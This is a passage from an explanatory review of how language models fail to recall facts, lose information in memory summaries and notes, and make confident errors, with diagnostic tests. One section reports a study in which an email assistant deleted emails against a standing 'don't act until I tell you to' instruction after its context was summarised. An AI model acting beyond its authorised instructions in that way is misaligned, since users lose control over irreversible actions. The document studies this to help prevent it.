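2. The model then answers four questions without the article. Two direct questions, worded differently, ask where Oasis played their first gig. Two reverse questions ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.
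3. The model attempts each task eight times, and another language model grades the answers.
4. The grade for a task is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out the few that are too vague to grade. The model passes if the grade is above 0.5.

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as known only if the model passes all four questions. The model answers the questions both with and without thinking, the study's term for step-by-step reasoning. The encoding tasks don't allow thinking, because the model might then work out the club's name instead of reproducing it.

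The results place each fact in one of five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

For example, a model might complete the article correctly and name the Boardwalk when asked about Oasis, but give the wrong band when asked about the Boardwalk. It has encoded the fact but does not know it in the study's sense. The profile is recall with thinking if thinking corrects the reverse answers, and recall failure if it does not. In the last profile, the model may have inferred the answer from other facts or guessed correctly.

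### Results for 13 models

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking, so most of their errors were recall failures.

Larger models mainly improved at encoding. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion weights failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the one with 27 billion failed to encode 23%. Recall failures became a larger share of the errors as the models grew.

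Rare facts were much harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages.

Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Researchers call this the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question about B with A. One explanation is that training stores the link in only one direction. To test this, Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers to each question. Reverse questions were then no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. They conclude that the models had stored the link in both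 directions but could not always recall it. However, a model that sees A among the possible answers can use the forward link from A to B, so the result does not prove that it stored the reverse one.

Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models designed for thinking had encoded but did not recall without it, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. None of the questions requires several steps of reasoning. Thinking also made the models' answers more consistent, so the gain didn't come from a wider range of guesses. The researchers infer that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored. It helped most where recall was weakest, raising GPT-5's recall by 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

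### How much the results show

Wikipedia is a standard part of training data, and other websites repeat many of its facts. So even results on its least-viewed pages are a poor guide to how well a model stores facts that appeared only once in its training text, such as the afternoon when a town library closes early. GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts in WikiProfile, but it may have stored a smaller share of the facts people ask about. A later section gives a bound on errors for facts that appeared only once.

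The behavioural definition of encoding can also misclassify facts in both directions. It may count a fact as encoded when the model only guessed the missing name from the text before it, which is typically about 100 words long. The researchers used a language model to screen out facts that were easy to guess, but some may remain. A model could also fail both encoding tasks even though its weights hold the fact.

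The gap between encoding and recall depends partly on the study's scoring, which counts a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of two encoding tasks, but as recalled only if it passes all four recall tasks. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task of either kind, and the results are independent. It would be scored as encoding 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but recalling only 0.9⁴ = 66% of them. A third of the facts would look like recall failures even though every task was equally hard.

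The same calculation could explain much of the gap between popular and rare facts. If a model had a 96% chance of passing each task for popular facts and an 89% chance for rare ones, the encoding rates would differ by only 1 percentage point, but the recall rates would differ by 22. In practice, results for the same fact are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller. Comparing direct with reverse questions avoids the problem because there are two of each.

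### Right answers that never appear

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for stored facts in a model's activations instead of relying on its answers. Its measure of knowledge, K, is much like AUROC but compares candidate answers to the same question. Given pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, K is the share in which the correct answer scores higher.

For example, if the right author of a book scores higher than three of four wrong authors, K is 0.75. The researchers calculate K with external scores, such as the probability of the answer's tokens, and with an internal score from a small classifier trained on the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score. In three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the internal K was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% higher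 for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

Each model gave 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book or married a given person. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the candidates. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it.

Any test based on repeated sampling can misjudge these cases, because after 1,000 wrong answers a tester would reasonably conclude that the model lacked the fact. But ranking an answer first is weaker evidence of knowledge than producing it. The classifier may sometimes favour the correct answer for another reason, such as that it names a better-known author, so the model may not have stored the fact in some of the 9% of cases.

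### Supplying the first token

People who can't quite remember a word often find it when they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open-weight models a similar cue by starting each reply with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. They excluded single-token answers from their main results because the cue would be the whole answer.

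The cue corrected 40% to 50% of the errors in 13 of the models and a smaller share in the three weakest. A random first token lowered accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer cues combined, which suggests that the model often went wrong at the start of its answer.

A cue can also help a model guess. If someone hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P", they may guess Paris without knowing it. To check for guessing, Sok and colleagues compared the correct start of an answer with the start of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another city. They chose wrong starts that the model had considered about as likely as the correct one. Four models continued more confidently after the correct start in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Stored knowledge therefore seems to play some part, but guessing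 could still explain many of the corrections.

Other evidence suggests that the cue brings out stored facts. Given 16 attempts with reasoning and no cue, Llama 3.1 8B reached the correct answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue corrects, compared with 59% of all its errors.

The method is useful only for diagnosis, since the tester must already know the answer. When Llama 3.1 8B scored 36 possible first characters itself, accuracy rose only a little, because the model usually gave its own wrong start the highest score. The first token can still help estimate confidence. On trivia questions, the model's uncertainty at that token separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as its average uncertainty over the whole answer.

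### Training that improves recall

Reinforcement learning can make stored facts easier to recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion weights to answer factual questions without reasoning first. Only correct answers earned a reward. The researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the models could not improve by memorising the test answers.

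On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, Llama's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%, and the other two models gained 13 to 14 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers helped much less.

To find out which errors the training repaired, Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from the original models. Training repaired about 52% of the errors when the correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times among the 128, and 6% to 13% even when it had never appeared. The original models nearly matched the trained ones when given 256 attempts at each question. Both results suggest that training mostly made existing answers more likely instead of adding new facts, although some repaired answers could be better guesses.

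The training produced no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The original models answered only about 4% to 5% of these correctly, so the training rarely had a correct answer to reward. The reward is also the same for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer, so this kind of training may improve recall without teaching a model to decline to answer when it lacks a fact.

### How a familiar name can switch off "I can't answer"

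A model that can't produce a fact should at least indicate this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what determines whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They built a more readable approximation of the network from features, which are units that often respond to a recognisable concept. They then strengthened or weakened groups of features in the original model to see how its answers changed.

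They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not recognise, and which sport Michael Jordan plays. Their account of the process is as follows:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default, whatever the question.
2. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, activates other features that strengthen this group. The model apologises and declines to name a sport.
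3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known names and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

When the researchers artificially strengthened the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

The process goes wrong when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about a less famous researcher.

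Familiarity with a name is therefore a poor sign that a model knows a particular fact about it. A chatbot may have seen thousands of sentences about a famous library and none about its current opening hours. Failed recall could cause the same problem, since a model with many stored facts about Oasis would treat the name as familiar even if it could not recall the club. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this.

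Their account is also incomplete. To affect the answers, they had to make changes that were large compared with normal activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. They chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and it gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### When the signal to abstain is too weak

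Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Their questions included some with no definite answer and others whose supporting text lacked the answer. Just before the model's first token, they measured a margin:

Δ = (highest logit of a token that begins an answer) − (highest logit of a token that begins an abstention)

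A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. In one example, an unanswerable question gave a margin of 3.25, so after the softmax the most likely answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as the most likely abstaining token.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so it reflected whether an answer was available. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do.

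The researchers then looked for the parts of each network that affected the margin most, which made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. The parts that pushed the model towards answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that pushed it towards abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Moderately strengthening the abstaining parts reduced answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but raised the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32% to 42%.

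A small classifier that read these parts separately did better than the margin. It was right about whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often, and it cut wrongly declined questions from 32% to 13%. The networks therefore contained more information about whether to answer than they used in their decisions.

The two accounts differ on the order of events. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, abstaining is the default and familiarity turns it off, whereas in these ten models the push towards answering builds up first. The studies used different models, methods and questions, so both could be right. Nguyen and colleagues examined only unanswerable questions, so their findings may not explain wrong answers to answerable ones, such as the question about Oasis.

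### Specific answers about unfamiliar people

A model that lacks a fact can give a less specific answer instead of guessing or declining. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers try to be as informative as the conversation requires while saying only what they have reason to believe. Someone who doesn't know where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born might say "somewhere in Australia" instead of naming a state. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) call this a Gricean retreat and test whether language models do it.

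Researchers gave Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, unfinished sentences about real people, companies and products, then replaced the names with invented ones of a similar kind. They searched the models' training text for a sample of the invented names and confirmed that most were absent or very rare. Simple classifiers on the models' activations could distinguish real names from invented ones, with an AUROC above 0.9 for most types of fact in models with more than 2 billion weights. Other classifiers could predict whether the model was about to give a specific answer or a general one.

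The models mostly gave specific answers even for the invented names, where no specific answer could be correct. When the researchers compared the probabilities of ready-made endings, the larger models still rated a wrong specific ending as more likely than a correct general one. The smallest models rated general endings as more likely, perhaps because they had not learned rare names well enough to give them a high probability.

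These results fit the idea that models can represent unfamiliarity without acting on it, but the evidence is limited. Another language model generated the names, so the classifiers may have detected something artificial in them. Pythia models have also not been trained as assistants, so they have not learned to decline questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved similarly without its chat format, completing a sentence about Michael Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". The findings may therefore apply more to text prediction than to current chatbots.

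### Damage from later training and editing

A model can lose access to a fact after learning it. The same weights help store many facts, so training on new material can disrupt answers the model used to give correctly. Engineers call severe losses catastrophic forgetting. Knowledge editing instead changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact, such as "Thursday" instead of "Wednesday" for the day the library closes early.

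A wrong answer after such a change does not show that the model has lost the old fact, just as a wrong answer in general does not show that the model never learned the fact. Calderon and colleagues mention that learning new facts in post-training may make a model worse at using older ones. The reinforcement learning results suggest that later training can also make old facts easier to recall.

A tester can tell these cases apart by running the encoding tasks and recall questions before and after the change. If the model still completes the original text but no longer answers the questions, the change probably damaged recall. If the model fails every test it used to pass, it may have lost the fact.

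An edited fact needs its own tests. The chatbot might answer "Thursday" to the question used for the edit but still give "Wednesday" when someone asks which afternoon is too late to return a book. The tester should try rephrased and reversed questions, related facts such as the weekend hours, and a sample of unrelated facts. The tester can also check whether the model becomes less confident about any facts it has lost, because a name could remain familiar after the details have gone, and the model might then keep answering with its usual confidence.

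### A diagnostic sequence

To diagnose a wrong answer, the tester should first confirm that the expected answer is correct and current, then try the changes below one at a time, asking each version eight times in new conversations. A version passes if at least five of the eight answers are correct.

| Step | Example | What a pass suggests | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | "Which venue hosted the first Oasis concert?" | The original wording caused the failure | The new wording may contain a hint |
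| Reverse | "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" | The model can recall the fact in the other direction | A famous band is an easy guess |
| Cue | Supply "Board", or the text that comes before the name in an article | The model has probably encoded the fact | The cue may give the answer away, as "Th" does for a day of the week |
| Allow thinking | Ask the original question with reasoning switched on | The fact is available with more computation | The model may have worked it out from other facts |
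| Offer choices | List four clubs and shuffle them each time | The model can pick out the answer but not produce it | Guessing, or ruling out the other options |

A model can still pass by guessing when a question is repeated. If it always picks the same club out of four, whatever their order, it will pass the last step for about a quarter of the facts it lacks. The tester can estimate how often this happens by running the same steps on invented facts, such as the first gigs of bands that do not exist, with arbitrary answers marked as correct. If the model passes the cue step for 20% of the invented facts and 25% of the real ones, the cue has revealed very little stored knowledge.

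If a model fails every step for a fact, the fact is probably missing, but this isn't proof. In the reinforcement learning study, training led the model to give some correct answers that had never appeared in 128 attempts. Either way, a chatbot that needs the fact should receive it in its context, for example from the library's current timetable.

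## Checking saved notes and conversation history for errors

A chatbot's weights do not change while people use it. To use something from an earlier conversation, the model has to receive it again as text in its context. That text can be missing or wrong, and the model often has nothing to check it against.

### How earlier information gets back to the model

In a short conversation, the program sends the model every earlier message along with each new one, so the model reads the whole conversation again before each reply.

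A long conversation eventually exceeds the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. The program may then cut off the oldest messages, or use compaction, in which a model summarises them and the conversation continues from the summary. The full history can stay in storage, but as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, the model then works only from the shortened version.

Many assistants also save short notes in a searchable store for later conversations. When a message arrives, the program searches the store, usually for notes that share words with the message or have a similar meaning, and adds the best matches to the context.

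### One appointment, from message to reminder

Suppose a user writes, "My dentist's appointment is on Tuesday at three, but don't confirm it until I've spoken to my manager."

If the program later cuts this message off, the model can notice only if something else refers to it, such as the question "Have you confirmed the dentist yet?" If the user asked "Am I free on Tuesday?" instead, the model would have no sign that anything was missing and would probably answer yes.

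If the program summarises the conversation instead, the summary might read "Dentist on Tuesday at three, not yet confirmed." This leaves out the condition about the manager, but everything left is true, so the model has no reason to look for more. It may then confirm the appointment.

The assistant might also save a note that contains a guess. For example, if the user once mentioned living in Leeds, the assistant might write "dentist in Leeds" even though the user never said where the dentist was. It could still check this during that conversation, but in later conversations it receives only the note, which looks like any other fact.

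False information can come from outside too. The clinic might email a reminder meant for another patient, and the assistant might save the date. The model could catch the mistake from the name on the email, but not from a note that contains only the date. People can also tamper with notes. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) warns that this can affect an assistant's answers and actions in later conversations.

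If the user then moves the appointment to Thursday by telephone, the note goes out of date. A timestamp would show the note's age, but most week-old notes about appointments are still right.

The search can also miss a note that exists. If the user asks "When am I having my tooth out?", a search for shared words may not find the note about the dentist. The model can't tell whether the search missed a note or no such note was saved, so it can accurately say "I found no record of that" but not "You have no appointment." As Deng and Sinchaisri point out in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), a search that always returns a fixed number of notes fills the context even when the store doesn't contain the answer. The model might then receive a note about the cat's vet appointment and give that date.

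### What summaries leave out

Some loss of information is unavoidable when space for notes is limited. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that tosses a coin many times and may later need the result of any one toss. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. If the space allows only 100 possible summaries, at least one summary must stand for 11 or more sequences, and the assistant can't tell from that summary which sequence occurred.

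Real conversations are more repetitive than coin tosses, so a good summary may keep everything that matters. But *KVMem* (2026) points out that the summariser has to choose what to keep before anyone knows the later questions. Summaries tend to lose exact numbers and exceptions to rules first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). In a long task, the program also makes each new summary from the previous one, so a detail that one summary omits will be missing from all later ones.

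Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what happens to a user's instructions when a conversation is summarised. They had an assistant based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." After about 100,000 tokens, the program summarised the conversation and the user sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The assistant deleted no emails before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

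The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and the assistant deleted emails in 2 of those (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (37%). With the instruction repeated after the summary, the assistant still deleted emails in 13 sessions, down from 30, so losing the instruction was not the only problem.

In a larger test with 15 different instructions, the summaries kept 17% of them on average. The researchers made the chat histories in this test by joining about 128 unrelated conversations, so an instruction at the start could easily look irrelevant by the end. But the summaries did little better with real instructions from software projects, where no method kept more than 28.6%.

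### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Some assistants write general lessons from their past work and revise them after each new task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any notes. The model was given the correct solutions and updated its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

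The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. They ran a fairer comparison with ten repeats on 33 puzzles. GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% on average without notes and 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting.

Zhang and colleagues found that the rewritten notes grouped dissimilar puzzles together and left out the conditions under which a lesson applied. A model that reads such a note later has no examples to check it against. Keeping raw records of past work usually worked about as well as rewriting them into lessons, and sometimes better.

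Newer models had a milder version of the problem when they managed their own notes. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 78% without notes to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still higher than without notes.

### Unconfirmed and outdated notes

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often memory systems save an assistant's mistakes. In its simulated conversations, the assistant sometimes mentions something false about the user, and the user neither confirms nor denies it. The researchers could check five systems for this, and those systems saved between 19% and 55% of the false statements.

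The most cautious system, Memobase, saved the fewest false statements but also only 15% of the true facts it should have saved. MemOS saved 74% of the true facts and 55% of the false statements. A low rate of false notes is therefore unimpressive if the system saves very little.

Five of the six systems tested also missed more than half of the updates to facts about the user, often because they had never saved the original fact.

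Software can remove old values if it can identify which notes are about the same thing. Deng and Sinchaisri gave each fact a label, such as "Alex's weekly meeting time", and had the program retire the old value when a new one arrived with the same label. None of the 1,200 test contexts then contained an outdated value. Without the labels, 70.3% did, although the researchers had deliberately made most facts change.

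However, if the program gives a new value the wrong label, it can retire a fact that is still true. When the researchers introduced this error in 5% of updates, 6.1% of questions lost their current answer. Language models also did poorly at matching new facts with old ones when nobody supplied a list of labels. On a public set of conversations, they matched at most 6.2% of the changes.

A saved note can become outdated even if no later message contradicts it. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who says they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should no longer suggest a cycling route. They tested models and memory systems on 400 such cases with three questions each, and the best model got 55.2% right.

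### Longer histories and competing facts

Keeping the entire history in the context avoids the need to summarize or search it, but accuracy can still fall as the context grows. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice problems with unrelated essays between the background information and the question, as reported in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. With 30,000 tokens in all, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of the problems word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers used blank space instead of essays, and even when they hid the extra tokens from the model but kept the same distance between the background information and the question.

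In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes that length is the main cause, at least when a model only has to look something up. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text, a small Qwen model answered correctly at least 96% of the time. When similar statements about codes replaced the neutral text, accuracy was 11% to 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

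The harm came mostly from statements that gave the river a different code. But nothing in the text showed which code was right, so a low score does not prove that the model overlooked the original. Both studies could be correct, since Du and colleagues' problems required reasoning and Liu's did not. Liu also found that blank space lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Most of the models in both studies are small or old, so these effects may differ in size in current chatbots.

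In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) removed the ambiguity by numbering the facts and telling the models that higher numbers were newer. For each question, they gave two models four facts, including the newest answer. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the other three facts were unrelated. When an older answer replaced one of the unrelated facts, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B, and in every error the model gave the outdated answer.

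The test may exaggerate the problem, because many of the newer facts were false and the models may have relied on facts already stored in their weights. For example, the older fact correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the newer one named Thomas Kyd. Even so, the models did not always use the newer fact when a label showed which one was newer.

### Questions about facts the user never mentioned

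*MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 memory systems on simulated histories of 20 users. It asked about the same facts at eight points as each history grew, and about 100 things the user had never mentioned.

Accuracy fell for every system. On questions about a user's current situation, accuracy ranged from 50% to 70% at the first two points and from 26% to 45% at the last two. The systems invented answers to between 0.7% and 10.4% of the questions about things the user had never mentioned.

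Mem0 had the lowest rate of invented answers, seemingly mainly because it often declined to answer. When a question contained a false claim that the history contradicted, Mem0 corrected the claim only 14.6% of the time and declined to answer 82.5% of the time. Qwen3.5 35B, which read the full history, had the highest rate of invented answers but corrected 88.6% of the false claims.

Long and colleagues conclude that using information is a bigger problem for AI systems than finding it. In a sample of 300 questions, a simple search found the right conversation for 279, but the systems had answered 220 of those incorrectly. However, the systems had not used this search, and finding the right conversation is easier than finding the right sentence in it. Failed searches may therefore have caused some of the 220 wrong answers.

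In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) examined what was in the assistant's context. In 55 tasks, the context contained the latest value of a fact that had changed, such as a customer's new address, but the assistant acted on that value in only 30. The true number may be slightly higher than 30, because their automatic check sometimes missed a value that the assistant wrote in a different format.

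### The planted-fact test

A tester can measure these problems in a particular assistant by planting facts and asking for them later.

1. Write 100 facts that nobody could guess, such as "Mrs Okafor at number 14 has my spare key". Mention them in ordinary conversations, with plenty of unrelated material in between. Change 20 of them later on.
2. Write 50 similar questions about things the assistant was never told, such as who has the key to the shed.
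3. Put all 150 questions to a copy of the assistant with no history or notes. Replace any question about a planted fact that it answers correctly, because the wording must give the answer away. Mishra and Mishra ran a similar check, and assistants without memory completed none of the tasks that depended on earlier facts.
4. Ask for 25 of the facts in the same conversation, 25 after one summary, 25 after five summaries and 25 in a new conversation a month later. Spread the 50 other questions across the same delays.
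5. Save each answer, its confidence and the exact context the model received. Restore the assistant's memory after each question, or it may save its own answers as notes.

Here is an invented result.

| Questions | Correct fact | "No record" | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 planted facts | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| 50 facts never planted | not possible | 40 | 10 |

The assistant "remembered" 10 of the 50 absent facts, so its false-recall rate is 20%. With 50 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. The tester should always report this rate alongside the 80% for planted facts, because an assistant that always answered "no record" would have a false-recall rate of 0%.

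The reliability of a "no record" answer depends on how often people ask about absent facts. In this test the assistant gave that answer 52 times and was right 40 times (77%). But suppose only 50 of every 1,000 questions in real use are about absent facts. The assistant would answer "no record" to 40 of those and to 114 of the 950 questions about facts it had been given, so the answer would be right only 26% of the time.

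Counting the correct answers at each delay can show when the assistant loses facts. If the 80 correct answers divide into 24, 22, 19 and 15 from the shortest delay to the longest, the assistant is probably losing facts over time, although the difference between 24 and 22 could easily be chance.

To find the cause of each failure, the tester looks for the fact in the saved notes and then in the context the model received. If it is in neither, the assistant failed to save it or lost it in a summary. If it is in the notes but not in the context, the search missed it. If it is in the context, the model failed to use it. The 10 false recalls need the same check, because some may come from a false note and others from the model inventing an answer.

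The tester should also compare the assistant's average confidence in its false recalls with its average confidence in its correct answers. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.92, confidence barely helps to identify false memories.

### Comparing the safeguards

A checksum is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. The software stores the code with the note and calculates it again later. If the codes differ, the note has changed. But if the assistant saved the model's guess "dentist in Leeds" exactly as the model wrote it, the note would pass this check every time.

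| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | A note that changed after the assistant saved it | A falsehood that the assistant saved correctly |
| Source and date labels | Guesses and old values, if the model uses the labels | A change that nobody reported |
| Software that retires old values | An old value when the new one has the same label | A new value with the wrong label |
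| A separate list of instructions | Conditions that a summary would drop | Instructions that never reach the list |
| Complete log | Differences between the notes and the original messages | Anything that happened outside the log |

Labels are most useful when ordinary software acts on them, for example by leaving out notes marked as guesses or removing old values before the model receives them. Wang and colleagues similarly used a separate program to collect instructions and add them to each summary. This kept more than 90% of the instructions, compared with 17% for the summaries alone.

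A complete log lets a person or another program compare a note with the messages it came from. The log also has to keep the note's old values. Qin and Lu (2026) point out in *Memory of Memory* that an assistant can't recover an earlier value after overwriting it with a wrong update. Their system keeps the old value with its source and status, but gives the model only the current one.

The log should also record which notes the model received for each answer or action. If "dentist in Leeds" turns out to be a guess, the user can then find the train ticket that the assistant booked because of it. The log would not show that the appointment had moved to Thursday, because the user made that change by phone.

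## Searching for errors made with high confidence

An assistant that reads an outdated note about an appointment can be as confident as one that reads a current note, so people who check only the answers it is unsure about will miss the mistake.

Suppose the library's chatbot answers 10,000 enquiries. It gives 2,000 answers with confidence below 0.8, and 500 of them are wrong. It gives the other 8,000 with higher confidence, and 160 of those are wrong. If the librarians review every answer below 0.8, they find the 500 errors and miss the other 160. They could catch some of these by raising the threshold, but they would reach the errors with a confidence of 0.99 only after reviewing nearly every answer.

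Engineers often choose new training examples in the same way, by asking people to label the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. This practice, called uncertainty sampling, improves the model where its confidence is already low, but does little to correct errors made with high confidence, because nobody labels those cases.

### How a classifier becomes certain about unfamiliar objects

When the cat, dog and fox classifier receives a picture of a toaster, it could show its ignorance by giving each label a third. The softmax formula helps to explain why it often doesn't:

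pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σᵣ e^(zᵣ)

Here zₖ is the logit for label k, and the sum runs over all labels. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits, so any input that makes the gaps large produces near certainty.

Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks become almost certain about nearly any input if someone multiplies all its numbers by a large enough factor. The proof goes as follows:

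1. Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds. The possible inputs therefore fall into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit changes along a straight line.
2. As the factor grows, the input moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the input can't return to a region it has left. Eventually it stays in one region for good.
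3. In that region, each logit rises or falls at a constant rate. Unless two labels tie for the fastest rise, the leading logit pulls further and further ahead.
4. The softmax turns these growing gaps into a probability that approaches 1.

The table shows this for the earlier example, leaving out the constant terms.

| Factor | Logits for cat, dog and fox | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
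| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 10, 5, 0 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995 |

This calculation does not depend on whether the input looks like a cat. Temperature scaling does not solve the problem, since a temperature of 2 only means that the factor must be twice as large.

The theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, including one on a network trained to sort CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. This pushed the values outside the valid range, but when the researchers forced them back into it, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images.

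The same network's confidence averaged 0.95 on new photographs of things it was trained to recognize and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which match none of its labels. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the first set would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

To reduce this overconfidence, Hein and colleagues made half of each training batch noise and trained the network to give every label the same probability for it. During training, a program also altered the noise to find versions that raised the network's confidence. Average confidence on house numbers fell to 0.26, and accuracy on familiar photographs did not fall. However, average confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, a collection similar to the familiar photographs but with different categories. The training therefore helped most with images that looked very different from the familiar ones. Scaling up the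 noise still made the network nearly certain, though it took a median factor of 45.

Some classifiers avoid the problem by design. In a radial basis function network, each label's score depends on the input's distance from the training examples and falls to zero far from them, so the softmax gives every label the same probability there. Hein and colleagues consider getting the same guarantee from commonly used networks an important open problem.

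### Detecting unfamiliar inputs by score, distance or density

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a number for how familiar it seems and flags the input if the number is too low.

The simplest detectors use the classifier's own outputs, such as its highest probability. The energy score uses the logarithm of Σᵣ e^(zᵣ), the total that the softmax divides by. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, but the logarithms of their totals are 2.4 and 12.4. If familiar photographs tend to produce larger totals, this score keeps useful information that the softmax discards.

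Other detectors measure how far an input's activations in a late layer of the network are from the average activations for each known label. The Mahalanobis distance scales this difference by the usual spread. For example, if one activation averages 10 for cats with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away. The full calculation combines all the activations and allows for correlations between them.

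Engineers can also train a separate model to detect unfamiliar images by their low probability density, which is roughly how likely an image is among the training images. But *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that several kinds of density model, after training on CIFAR-10, gave higher densities to images of house numbers than to the images of dogs, trucks and horses they had learned from. The paper also reports signs of the same problem with other pairs of image collections.

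The most probable outcome can still be untypical. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect something was wrong. A detector that flagged only improbable sequences would miss it.

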